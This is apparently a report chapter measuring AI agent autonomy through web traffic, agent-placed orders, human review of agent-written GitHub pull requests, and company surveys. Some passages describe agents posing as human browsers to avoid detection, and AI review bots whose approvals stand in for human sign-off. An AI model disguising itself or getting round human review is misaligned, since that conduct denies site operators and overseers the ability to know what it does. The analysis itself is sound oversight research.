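Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in November the committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important financial functions to be limited. It also cites a survey in which only 2% of financial firms said they used agents with broad autonomy. These findings don't contradict the rapid growth in payment tools, because a hobbyist's cryptocurrency wallet is likely to have a server on GitHub, while a bank's settlement system is not.

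## Agent traffic on model marketplaces, browsers and websites

Traffic data show some of what agents from many companies actually do, while counts of public tools show what agents could do. HUMAN Security, which sells protection against bots, saw about eight times as many agent requests on its customers' sites in October 2026 as in August, according to Search Engine Journal's *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*. Online shops received most of the increase. But most requests only read a page, and a log of requests doesn't show whether a person approved a purchase.

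### OpenRouter and Comet

OpenRouter is a marketplace through which developers send requests to models from many providers. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of its traffic, reports that requests involving tool calls accounted for about 15% of tokens by late 2025.

As with Codex, token counts are a poor measure of how many actions agents take. OpenRouter's users also differ from the companies in Anthropic's sample, where software engineering made up half of all tool calls. When Stein compared OpenRouter's traffic with his tool counts, he assigned roleplay, which made up 17% of OpenRouter's tokens, to the arts. The data excludes customers who buy directly from a laboratory.

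Perplexity, an AI search company, has published data on use of the agent in its Comet browser, sorted by the user's occupation. According to Stein, people in knowledge-intensive occupations use it most. Website data such as HUMAN's are instead sorted by type of site, so if a lawyer has Comet book a hotel, the booking counts under the legal profession in Perplexity's data and under travel in HUMAN's.

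*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents the features of deployed agents, found that Comet carries on by itself once a user has started it, while ChatGPT Agent stops for approval before sensitive operations. But evidence about Comet users now covers only a small part of the market. Search Engine Journal reports that Comet made 41% of the agent requests HUMAN saw in August 2026 and only 3.6% in October. Comet's requests fell by about 30%, and the rest of the drop in share came from growth in other agents' requests.

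### Telling agents from crawlers, bots and people

HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) divides AI traffic into three types. Training crawlers collect pages in bulk to build models. Scrapers fetch current information, such as a price, for an AI product to use in an answer. Agents move through a site as a customer would, filling in forms and sometimes paying. None of the three types includes older bots, which follow a fixed script, for example to try stolen passwords.

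Many headline figures for "agents" mostly count crawlers. Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026) reports nearly 25 billion "AI agent" requests in the third quarter of 2026 on the network of DataDome, a competitor of HUMAN. Two Meta bots that collect and index pages made half of them. Agents that drive a browser made 58.2 million requests in September, less than 1% of the quarter's monthly average. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) uses an even broader definition, counting all non-human traffic as "agent traffic", which puts the share above 50%. Cloudflare's review of 2025 reported a more than 15-fold rise in "user action" crawling, which reads pages but doesn't buy anything.

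Akamai, another large network company, has published figures that are hard to reconcile. Its *Commerce Becomes the Epicenter for AI Bot Attacks and Agentic Fraud* (2026) reports that AI bots made up 47.9% of all traffic to commerce sites in December 2025, but an earlier release put AI bots at nearly 1% of bot traffic across Akamai's platform. The 47.9% may instead be the share of AI bot traffic that went to commerce sites, which would be much less surprising. In either case, training crawlers accounted for more than 70% of the AI bot activity on commerce sites, so neither figure is a good measure of agent traffic.

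A security firm can start looking for agents by checking the user-agent string, the name that each visitor's software sends, but any software can send any name. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an online marketplace that received 414,210 visits in one October week under the name of a popular consumer agent. All were failed sign-in attempts by an attacker trying stolen passwords. That week, the security firm Cequence counted only about two thirds as many genuine agent visits across five industries.

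Digital signatures are harder to fake. Under a scheme called Web Bot Auth, an agent signs its requests and the website checks the signature against a key the agent's operator has published. This only works if operators sign consistently. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in September, and Search Engine Journal reports that half of Muse's requests on DataDome's network on 10 November were unsigned.

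Firms therefore also look at where requests come from and how the visitor behaves. Muse runs in a cloud browser, and 99.3% of its requests in a DataDome sample came from cloud and content-delivery networks instead of home connections. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of AI use by survey respondents, found that Perplexity's agent pastes in its answers, which the survey page can detect. *FP-Agent* (2026) develops fingerprints based on such signs for seven browsing agents.

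An agent can still pass as a person for weeks. Pogorelec describes one that signed in to a telecom company's site, completed the extra security check, read bills and put devices in shopping carts while presenting itself as an ordinary desktop browser. It made between 19,000 and 32,000 requests a day. It was exposed when nearly all of its traffic switched to a new browser version within 48 hours, as if one operator had updated every machine, while the company's human customers took about two weeks to switch.

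Nobody can say how often agents pass as people, because counts of agent traffic leave out the ones that succeed. Agents that share a person's own browser, such as Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, are probably the most often missed. Missing agents makes the totals too low and can also exaggerate growth. If a firm learns to recognise an existing agent in September, that agent's traffic appears to begin in September.

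### Growth by industry

The most quoted growth rate comes from HUMAN Security's annual report, in which agent traffic rose 7,851%, or nearly 80-fold, in 2025. Fortune (2026) cites it as part of a surge "everywhere you look". But HUMAN says the traffic started from a very low level, and three industries received 94% of it.

Agent traffic grew by far the fastest in percentage terms but, by a rough calculation from the report's other figures, added the fewest requests. For every 100 AI requests in January 2025, there were about 287 in December. Training crawlers accounted for about 122 of the extra 187, scrapers for about 59, and agents for about five.

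For 2026, HUMAN Security's monthly *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) gives each industry's share of agent requests and the change in total requests, but not the number of requests. The table sets total agent requests in May at 100, with the other figures calculated from the published percentages.

| Industry | May | August | Added | Growth factor, May to August | Growth factor, August to October |
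|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-commerce | 40.5 | 65 | **+24** | 1.6 | about 10 |
| Media | 43.4 | 51 | +7 | 1.2 | at most about 4.5 |
| Travel | 13.7 | 23 | +9 | **1.7** | at least about 9 |
| Financial services | about 1 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.6 | no data |
| All agent requests | 100 | 140 | +40 | 1.4 | about 8 |

The last column is based on the October report, as Search Engine Journal describes it. E-commerce received about 60% of requests, travel came second and media third. If all other industries together received no more than 2%, travel must have received at least 19% and media at most 20%, which gives the limits in the table. E-commerce added the most requests, but travel may have grown by a larger factor.

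Measured growth in agent traffic to financial sites depends heavily on the starting month. This traffic rose 124% in May, a figure HUMAN Security put in its headline, then fell by nearly half in June. By August it was about a quarter above its April level but almost half below its May level. Financial sites received about 0.4% of agent requests in August, so even a doubling would add very little to total agent traffic. Other small categories are just as unstable. In April, HUMAN Security recorded a 254% rise for government sites and a 97% fall for education sites.

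Trading programs normally send orders straight to an exchange's API without loading a web page, so they wouldn't appear in this data. The low figure for finance therefore doesn't mean that agents rarely trade. Agents that work inside a bank's or retailer's own systems are also missing.

The industry shares also depend on which companies buy the security firm's product. E-commerce and retail accounted for about 20% of agentic browser traffic on DataDome's network early in 2026, with real estate at 17% and travel at 15%, according to figures that TechIntelPro republished. HUMAN put e-commerce at around 40% that spring, and real estate isn't among the industries it reports. A single new customer with a large website could change these percentages.

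The two firms agree more closely on the recent rise. Between August and September, agent requests roughly tripled on HUMAN's network, and agentic browser requests grew 4.7-fold on DataDome's. Even without Muse, DataDome's figure more than tripled, from 12.5 million requests to 38.7 million, according to Help Net Security. The rise is one of the better-supported findings in this kind of data because two competitors with different customers both saw it, and DataDome published the starting number of requests.

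### Reading, signing in and paying

Product and search pages received 85% of the agent requests HUMAN saw in October, up from 76.4% in May. Checkout and payment pages received 1.9%, down from 2.4%, but the number of requests to them rose roughly ninefold, from 2.4 to about 21 on the scale of the table above.

Sign-in and account pages together received about 12% of requests in May and nearly 13% in August. The share going to sign-in pages fell in August, while the share going to account pages rose. HUMAN Security suggests that users prefer to sign in themselves but increasingly let agents manage their accounts afterwards. That is plausible, but each change is only about a percentage point, and the data don't show whether the user or the agent typed the password.

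These figures are shares of requests, and an agent may load dozens of product pages before making one purchase. Cequence counted whole visits instead. In its sample of 281,627 agent visits in mid-October, 85% only read or compared products. About one in seven went on to book, buy, sign in or manage an account, Pogorelec reports.

DataDome found that 8.9% of sampled Muse requests reached pages it considers sensitive, mostly forms. Login, payment, account creation and shopping cart pages together received only about 1.7% of Muse's requests.

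Some requests also fail because the website blocks them. Sites on HUMAN's network blocked 21.9% of agent traffic in August, up from 8.9% in May.

### Orders placed by agents

An order is better evidence that an agent acted than a visit to a checkout page is. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) counts purchases that agents completed at shops using its fraud protection. From 26 to 30 November 2026, these purchases were at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. Forter doesn't give the number of orders in either year, just as OpenAI doesn't give the numbers behind its growth factors by profession.

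The more useful comparison is between the first week of September and the end of November, when agents placed 16 times as many orders. Some agents, including ChatGPT's shopping feature, use a protocol that gives them direct access to the shop's checkout. Others, including Muse and xAI's Grok, fill in the shop's web pages as a person would. The share of agent orders placed through web pages rose from 15% in the week of 7 September to 80% in the week of 23 November. If total orders rose 16-fold between those weeks, orders through web pages rose about 85-fold and protocol orders almost fourfold.

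Agents thus spread mainly through shops' existing pages, even where shops haven't adopted special payment tools, so counts of those tools don't measure this growth.

Agents also made fairly large purchases, averaging $218 per order during the peak season, compared with $98 for direct purchases. Over the 90 days to 29 November, travel orders averaged $509 and food deliveries $119, and 4% of all agent orders exceeded $1,000.

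The mix of agents differs between firms, which suggests that each firm misses some agent traffic. Grok placed 19% of the agent orders Forter recorded in late November but made only 0.7% of the agent requests HUMAN recorded in October. Forter lists no orders from Comet. Comet's users may seldom let it pay, or Forter may be counting its orders as human ones.

Every firm in this comparison sells products or advice that become more attractive as agent traffic grows. HUMAN, DataDome and Cequence sell ways to identify and control agents, and Forter advises shops not to block them along with ordinary bots. HUMAN's monthly series is more credible than the annual growth rate because it also reports declines, which a firm that only wanted to impress customers could have left out. Total agent traffic fell by 4.3% in May and 3.8% in July.

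### Why an order doesn't show who approved it

HUMAN Security's data can't support its annual report's description of agents completing checkout as "autonomous transaction execution without direct human involvement". According to its monthly reports, the company classifies requests by the page they reached, not by what the agent's user intended, and a request for a checkout page may not lead to an order.

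A shop may receive nearly identical requests whether or not a person reviews an agent's purchase. Suppose three people each have an agent buy the same $90 pair of shoes. The first checks the final total and presses "confirm". The second asked for running shoes under $100 and sees the choice only when the parcel arrives. The third takes over the browser at the last step and completes the payment. Only the second purchase is unreviewed. PPC Land makes a similar point about sign-ins, where an agent acting for a customer looks much like a thief taking over the account, because server logs record neither intent nor authorisation.

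An agent's design is better evidence of human review than its traffic is. A person has probably reviewed a purchase to some extent if the agent stops before payment, but may not have if it continues without stopping. This is still uncertain, because people can approve a prompt without reading it or watch an agent that never requests approval. The companies that make the agents could measure directly how often people confirm purchases, since confirmation requests pass through their products. They would need to publish, for each industry, how many purchases their agents made and how many a person confirmed first.

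## Whether people review the code that agents submit on GitHub

Outsiders can check whether humans review agents' work better in software than in any other domain, because code repositories usually record who approved each change. In a study of 2,860 public projects, the share of accepted agent-written changes that no human had reviewed fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, close to the rate for changes written by people. At one software company, meanwhile, the share of changes without human review nearly tripled to 32%.

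### From proposal to merge

Developers on GitHub usually make a change in a separate copy of the code, called a branch. They open a pull request, which is a proposal to add the change to the main version. Automated tests run, and other people can read the changed lines, comment, ask for revisions or approve. Someone with permission then merges the change into the main version or closes the pull request without merging it. Some projects require approval before a merge, but many don't.

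A coding agent can do everything up to the merge. Even if its user has switched on auto-approve, people can still check the result in the pull request. Tests catch some errors, but a change that has only passed its tests has not been reviewed by a person.

Researchers identify agents' pull requests by the traces agents leave. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, searched for Devin's bot account, for branch names beginning with "codex/", "copilot/" or "cursor/", and for the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude". This method misses agents that work on a developer's own computer and leave none of these traces. Some of the "human" pull requests in these studies are therefore partly the work of agents, which makes human and agent pull requests look more alike than they are.

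### Merge rates and speed in AIDev

AIDev, a collection by Li and colleagues, held 456,535 pull requests opened by five agents up to 22 June 2025, 90% of them by OpenAI's Codex. A later version, described in *AIDev* (2026), held 932,791 by 1 August. The total doubled in under six weeks, but agents weren't submitting code much faster than before. Codex alone averaged about 11,000 pull requests a day in its first five weeks, and all five agents together averaged about 12,000 a day after that.

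Most studies use only the more popular repositories, measured by stars. The first two columns of figures below come from Li and colleagues. The last comes from *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), which used the later version.

| Author | Merged, over 500 stars | Median time to merge | Merged, over 100 stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 3.9 hours | no data |
| Codex | 65.3% | 0.3 hours | 82.6% |
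| Claude Code | 52.5% | 6.9 hours | 59.0% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 2.4 hours | 65.2% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 2.2 hours | 53.8% |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 17.2 hours | 43.0% |

The early merge rates are somewhat too low because many pull requests were still open when the data ended, including nearly 30% of Copilot's. The gap between agents and people is also smaller in a closer comparison. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) compared pull requests made with Claude Code to others by the same developers in the same projects. Projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others. About 55% of the merged Claude Code pull requests went in as first submitted, a share similar to that of the human ones.

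The median of 18 minutes for Codex is weak evidence that many reviews were brief or didn't happen, because it includes time spent waiting for a reviewer. The person who gave the agent its task may be ready to check the result immediately, while a colleague's pull request may wait hours for a five-minute review.

### How many changes nobody reviewed

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests from repositories with at least 100 stars. It found that 61% had no recorded review by a person or an AI, most of the rest had only AI reviewers, and a person took part in reviewing 16%.

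That low figure says more about the projects than about the agents. Some of the repositories also had human-written pull requests in the dataset, and there the two groups look similar:

| Who reviewed the pull request | Written by agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only AI | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| At least one person | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In the remaining repositories, people reviewed only about 10% of agents' pull requests.

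These figures include pull requests that no project merged, which had no effect on any product. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked merged pull requests over time in 2,860 repositories that had at least ten stars and contained work by both agents and people. The share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, while the share for people's pull requests stayed at about 14%. The median time to merge an agent's pull request rose from about 20 minutes to two or three hours.

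Projects may have learned to treat agents' code the way they treat people's. A change in the mix of agents could also explain part of the fall. Codex dominated in mid-2025, and if slower-moving agents such as Copilot later came to submit a larger share of the code, the overall rate would have fallen even if no team had changed its habits. Agarwal and colleagues don't break the trend down by agent.

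The unreviewed share of agents' merged pull requests fell by a factor of about four, so the number merged without review still rose if the total more than quadrupled in the same months. That is plausible, given that the number of engineers using Codex at OpenAI's enterprise customers later grew fivefold within months.

The 12% is also a pooled figure, so busy projects affect it most. When Agarwal and colleagues gave every project equal weight and averaged over the whole period, the no-review rate was 34.5% for agents' changes and 30.5% for people's.

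The same averages show a larger difference in who does the reviewing. The developer who set the agent to work was the only person in the discussion for 40.1% of agents' merged changes, while the author was the only person for 21.5% of human-written changes. An agent's change still counts as reviewed here if that developer read the code before merging it, but the team lost the second reader it would often have had.

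People who comment on a pull request may not have read the code. Duma and colleagues found that 28% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human-written pull requests.

Conversely, a change with no recorded review may still have had a person's approval, since somebody usually has to press the merge button. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied this in five repositories where almost all the agent pull requests came from Devin. These projects merged 61% of the human pull requests that nobody else had approved, and in most of those cases the author pressed the button. They merged only 12% of the unapproved agent pull requests.

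### How closely reviewers look

Reviewers may become less critical as they get used to agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in the first seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between people's first reviews and their last. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same months.

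Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation, because the reviewers who became more approving also cut back most on comments. But better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments. The agents received updates during 2025, and the study did not measure code quality. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites contrary evidence from an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code.

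This is compatible with the trend that Agarwal and colleagues found, because people may be reviewing more of agents' changes but doing so less thoroughly. The periods also differ, as Yu's data end in July 2025, before much of the fall in unreviewed changes.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) has the most recent public figures, which run to June 2026 and cover 224 organisations with AI projects on GitHub. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests that showed no trace of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did show a trace, but the gap disappears when every contributor is weighted equally.

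The number of comments per line of code fell much more. Per thousand lines, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Very roughly, then, reviewers were writing as many comments as before on nearly three times as much code.

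Review was rarest for accounts that merged 300 or more pull requests in a quarter, usually with automated tools. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024. At its lowest point since then, the share was under 30%, or about 40% in repositories that were continuously active. The study didn't check whether these accounts were using AI.

### AI reviewing AI

In the repositories where Duma and colleagues compared agents' pull requests with people's, AI was the only reviewer for 41% of the agents' pull requests and 35% of the people's, so AI review has spread well beyond agents' code. In this report, changes reviewed only by AI count as unreviewed.

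The review bot often comes from the same company as the agent. Li and colleagues found that Copilot's review bot wrote 91% of the bot reviews on Copilot's pull requests. They warn that such a bot may overlook the kinds of error that the agent tends to make.

GitHub's Copilot reviewer can now submit approvals that count towards a project's required number (Manji, 2026, *Who Approved This?*). Requiring one approval for every change therefore no longer guarantees that a person looked at it. Future studies will have to check who gave each approval, but the account name may not show whether it was a person. At Manji's own fintech startup, the only approval for 27% of 263 merges was one that an agent had submitted through his account.

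### What public repositories leave out

The 33,596 pull requests that Duma and colleagues examined make up less than 4% of the full AIDev collection. Most of the rest are in small repositories, many of them probably hobby projects with a single developer. That developer merges changes without review, whether they or an agent wrote them. Including these projects would raise the unreviewed share, but mostly because they have nobody else to review the code. These studies also don't count the changes that many hobbyists add directly to the main version without a pull request.

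A developer can read all of an agent's code in an editor without leaving a record on GitHub. This is probably common with Claude Code and Cursor, which people mainly use on their own computers. The no-review rates are therefore upper limits on the share of code that nobody read, except where a recorded review was only a formality.

The largest gap in the evidence is company code, most of which is in private repositories. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used Microsoft's internal data on GitHub Copilot and found that public activity revealed only 24.2% of the people using GitHub's background coding agent in November 2025.

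### Inside one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the private records of a software company with several hundred engineers. The records cover 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of new pull requests as AI-authored.

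| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person other than the author | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

Total volume also grew, to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. If people still reviewed 89% of pull requests in early 2025, the number without human review rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32/11), while the number with it rose about 2.4-fold. This is one of the few cases where both the volume of work and the unreviewed share are known, and both increased.

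At the company, pull requests with the AI label were as likely to get a human reviewer as the same developer's other pull requests that month. Human review fell for both because each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Late in the period, the company also began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review.

The records don't show that the company shipped code unread, because the developer who used the AI may have read the code before submitting it. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but security flaws and poor design can take much longer to notice. The company placed no limit on staff use of AI tools, so He and colleagues regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

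### Does human review hold back finished software?

If people had to review all the code agents write, review would limit how much of it reaches users. Demirer and colleagues looked for such a limit by comparing over 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work in the background, about half a year after adoption.

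| Weekly output | Growth factor |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests opened | 2.5 |
| Projects contributed to | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to stages that still depend on people, including review. In their model, an agent's output has no value until a person has reviewed it. They fitted the model to the autocomplete results and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means extra code is a poor substitute for human effort at the next stage. But they assumed that review is necessary, and none of the six measures records whether any review took place.

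Pull request review cannot explain most of the decline, from 17.3 to 2.5, because it comes before anyone has opened a pull request. Developers may be checking the agent's edits at that point, but the decline may also reflect agents' tendency to write longer code for the same job. Review could contribute to the later decline from 2.5 to 1.3, but so could testing, product decisions and fixed release schedules. For example, a team that publishes one release a month would show no growth in releases even if it put three times as much into each.

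The company that He and colleagues studied provides some direct evidence that human review slows work down. AI-labelled pull requests there took about 20% longer than comparable ones to get from the first human review to a merge. Such delays give companies a reason to remove human reviewers. Despite the delay, the company doubled its output per developer, partly by having people review a smaller share of changes.

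Demirer and colleagues could test whether review holds releases back by comparing projects that require human approval with those that don't. If it does, releases should have grown faster in the projects that don't require approval.

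## Company surveys by vendors and consultancies

Surveys can cover the private companies that studies of public code leave out, but their 2026 results look contradictory. Three surveys by sellers of AI services or security software put the share of companies that let AI act without approval at 10%, 54–59% and 70%. A fourth survey, announced in Gravitee's *2.4 million AI agents operating at major firms with no human oversight* (2026), classes a third of all agents as fully autonomous.

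Most of the variation in survey results comes from differences in the questions. Roughly 7% to 24% of respondents report that AI acts alone in some broad or important way, but more than half report unsupervised action when a single task is enough to count. Repeated surveys mostly measure how many companies or workers use agents, so they provide little evidence about where unreviewed action is growing fastest.

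### What each survey asked

Avanade, a technology consultancy, commissioned the research firm Vanson Bourne to interview 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million in August and September 2026. The resulting *Build Beyond Limits: AI Reality Report* covers 11 markets, according to Gadgets Magazine's *79 percent of APAC firms say AI spending is too incremental* (2026).

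The managers described how much freedom five types of AI have in their own teams. For each type, Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* gives the combined share who said that the AI can act within defined rules without routine review or that it can finish whole processes with no human approval. This share ranges from 54% for generative AI to 59% for chatbots and virtual agents. The Tribune's *Indian companies trust AI with greater autonomy* separates the two answers for generative AI. Only 19% said that it completes defined processes without routine approval, which leaves about 35% who said that it can act within defined rules without routine review. Another 29% require explicit approval before it acts.

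Both answers can describe unreviewed action, but much of this AI isn't an agent. The five types include predictive analytics and robotic process automation, which is software that repeats a fixed series of steps. The figures are also suspiciously similar. Process automation scores 56% and text generators 54%, even though companies buy process automation so that nobody has to approve each step, while someone is usually waiting to read a text generator's output. Many managers may have given a general impression of AI at their company instead of considering each type.

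Illumio, which sells software that limits which systems on a company's network can connect to each other, surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, 70% said that their AI now makes decisions and takes actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. A single such change is enough for a yes, such as letting AI restart a frozen server while people still approve everything else. A company that let AI act without any approval two years ago and has changed nothing since could truthfully answer no.

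Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), an Indian IT services company, surveyed more than 1,300 executives in 25 countries and 12 industries. The Russian trade publication Sostav reports that 10% of their organisations let agents make decisions in several business functions at once without human approval. This excludes organisations whose agents act unsupervised in only one function, such as a bank whose agents handle every customer query but do nothing else. A separate TCS (2026) survey of over 800 senior retail executives found that 24% of retailers use AI for autonomous decision-making, which could include automatic price changes.

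Gravitee, which sells software for managing and securing agents, surveyed 750 technology leaders at US and UK firms. Its headline figure is a share of agents, whereas the other three surveys count companies or managers. Gravitee defines fully autonomous agents as "capable of making decisions and taking action without approvals", but doesn't specify how often they must do so.

One company could fit all four results. Suppose a retailer has ten agents and lets one, its customer service chatbot, issue refunds under $50 by itself. Staff approve everything the other nine do. The retailer would count as a yes for Avanade's chatbot question and Illumio's question, and as a no for TCS's. In Gravitee's survey, 10% of the retailer's agents would count as autonomous.

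### Stricter questions and lower figures

Other surveys from the same period asked narrower questions. The analyst firm HFS Research (2026) surveyed 505 executives at very large companies, and 7% reported operating with high autonomy in critical workflows. Darktrace, which sells AI for cyber defence, asked security professionals about their security operations centres, the teams that watch for attacks. Of those surveyed, 14% said AI can act independently in their centre, and 70% said it can act only with human approval.

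HFS and Genpact, which runs business processes for other companies, also surveyed 545 senior executives. Nearly 80% of organisations ran agentic AI under supervision, with people keeping final approval over most actions, according to Express Computer's *92% of executives say Agentic AI will fundamentally change business operations*. In Illumio's survey, about three in ten organisations would let an agent run a security investigation or change a live system with nobody checking its work.

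| Sponsor | What counts as a yes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HFS Research | High autonomy in critical workflows | 7% |
| TCS, all industries | Agents decide alone in several functions | 10% |
| Darktrace | AI can act independently in security operations | 14% |
| Avanade | Generative AI finishes a defined process without routine approval | 19% |
| Genpact and HFS | Comfortable giving agents broad autonomy | 22% |
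| TCS, retail | Uses AI for autonomous decisions | 24% |
| Illumio | Would allow certain unchecked security or system work | about 30% |
| Avanade | Generative AI acts within rules without routine review, or finishes a process | 54% |
| Illumio | Allows something that needed approval a year ago | 70% |

The samples differ, so the order of neighbouring rows could easily change. The overall pattern is more reliable because it also appears within single surveys. Among the same respondents, Avanade's figure falls from 54% to 19% and Illumio's from 70% to about 30% when the standard for autonomy is stricter. It seems likely that by 2026 most large companies let AI do something without approval, while only a minority gave it broad authority.

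Illumio's three in ten may be higher than Darktrace's 14% partly because it describes what organisations would let an agent do, while Darktrace's figure describes current practice in security teams. Some of the organisations in Illumio's figure may not have an agent doing that work yet.

### How 750 answers became 2.4 million agents

Nobody counted the 2.4 million unsupervised agents in Gravitee's headline. CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026) explains how the company calculated the total in its first survey, carried out in December 2025. Respondents reported an average of 36.9 agents per firm. Gravitee then multiplied this by government estimates of the number of firms with at least 250 employees, 77,000 in the US and 8,250 in the UK:

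**(77,000 + 8,250) × 36.9 ≈ 3.1 million agents**

The June 2026 release gives a total of 7,239,650 agents, calculated by multiplying survey averages by estimated numbers of firms. If the number of firms is unchanged, the average must have risen to about 85 agents per firm. Gravitee very probably did use the same firm counts, because the total is an exact multiple of 275, as it would be if Gravitee multiplied 77,000 US firms and 8,250 UK firms by separate averages with one decimal place. The number of fully autonomous agents, 2,445,553, is 33.78% of the total, rounded down.

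A few very high answers can raise an average like this a lot. If 740 respondents each reported 30 agents and the other ten reported 4,000, the average would be 83. Those ten answers would have added about 4.5 million agents to the estimate for the two countries. A median would show what a typical firm has, though it couldn't be used to calculate a national total.

The respondents may also come from unusually technical firms. Gravitee's method note lists chief technology officers, vice-presidents of engineering and heads of API management. A company with a head of API management probably runs more software than the average firm with 250 employees, such as a haulage company or a chain of care homes. The calculation nevertheless applies the same average to all 85,250 firms.

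A survey of over 1,500 IT decision-makers by Jitterbit (2026), which sells automation software, implies a much lower total. Businesses that had deployed agents had an average of 28 each. At that average, the 85,250 firms would have about 2.4 million agents, roughly as many as Gravitee classes as unsupervised.

Applying the one-third share to the total also assumes that it is the share of all agents combined. If Gravitee instead averaged the percentages that respondents gave, a firm with few agents counted as much as a firm with many. Suppose one firm has 10 agents, six of them autonomous, and another has 190, of which 19 are autonomous. The average of 60% and 10% is 35%, but only 25 of the 200 agents, or 12.5%, are autonomous.

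It is also unclear what respondents counted. In other releases from 2026, Gravitee describes AI agents as digital workers that carry out complex tasks "without human interference". By that description, every agent would be unsupervised, not just a third. The survey is decent evidence that technology leaders believe many of their agents run without approval, but the 2.4 million figure shouldn't be used as a count.

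### Whether respondents can know

In Illumio's survey, 84% of respondents claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. At least 35% therefore claimed visibility without a full record of agents' actions. Both answers can be true, because someone can know which databases an agent may open without knowing what it did there. But respondents without a full record can only guess how many actions went unreviewed.

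Other security surveys show similar gaps. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found that 68% of organisations believe they have strong visibility, while 82% have unknown agents in their systems. If both figures describe the same respondents, at least half believe this and still have unknown agents. In a survey of 202 technology and security leaders reported by Infosecurity Magazine, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% limited agents to that level, and 47% had no reliable inventory of their agents. These gaps matter for Gravitee's survey, which depends on people knowing how many agents their company runs.

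Claims of visibility fall sharply as the wording becomes more demanding:

- 23% report full visibility into the agents they run, in a survey of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders described in Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps*. The sponsor, Rubrik, considers even that figure a likely overestimate.
- 12.5% can consistently trace what an agent did from the first instruction to the outcome, according to ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*, which covers a survey by Salt Labs.
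- 6% claim to see the full scope of their AI systems in a survey by Netskope (2026), where 94% report gaps in visibility.

These blind spots could make the estimates too low or too high. A manager who doesn't know about an agent that a colleague set up can't report it, and such agents are probably among the least supervised. But respondents may also exaggerate how advanced their company is. Veja's *Sua empresa é tão avançada em IA quanto diz?* reports that 79.6% of the Brazilian executives in Avanade's survey said their company presents itself as more mature in AI than it is.

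Some AI output may also go unreviewed even where company rules require approval. In the same survey, 45% of managers believed that their staff use AI output without checking its accuracy or suitability.

Answers also vary with the respondent's job. Darktrace found that 18% of executives thought AI had high autonomy in their security operations, compared with 14% of all respondents. Most of these surveys question senior staff, so they may overstate autonomy slightly if executives are further from the daily work than the analysts who handle alerts.

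### What the sponsors sell

Many of the high figures come from companies that sell control over AI. Gravitee published its one-third figure before its documentary *AI Agents: How Do We Take Back Control?* premiered. Gravitee's *More AI agents now work in the US economy* (2026) announced both the growth in agents and a new product for governing them. Illumio, Netskope, Rubrik and Salt sell security products, so they benefit commercially from a gap between confidence and control.

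Service companies such as TCS and Genpact earn money by helping clients deploy AI, so they can benefit from survey results showing that few companies have achieved autonomy, which suggest that the rest need help. Avanade has reason to welcome both results in its own report, which presents managers as willing to let AI act and finds that 87% want a more effective way to approve and control it.

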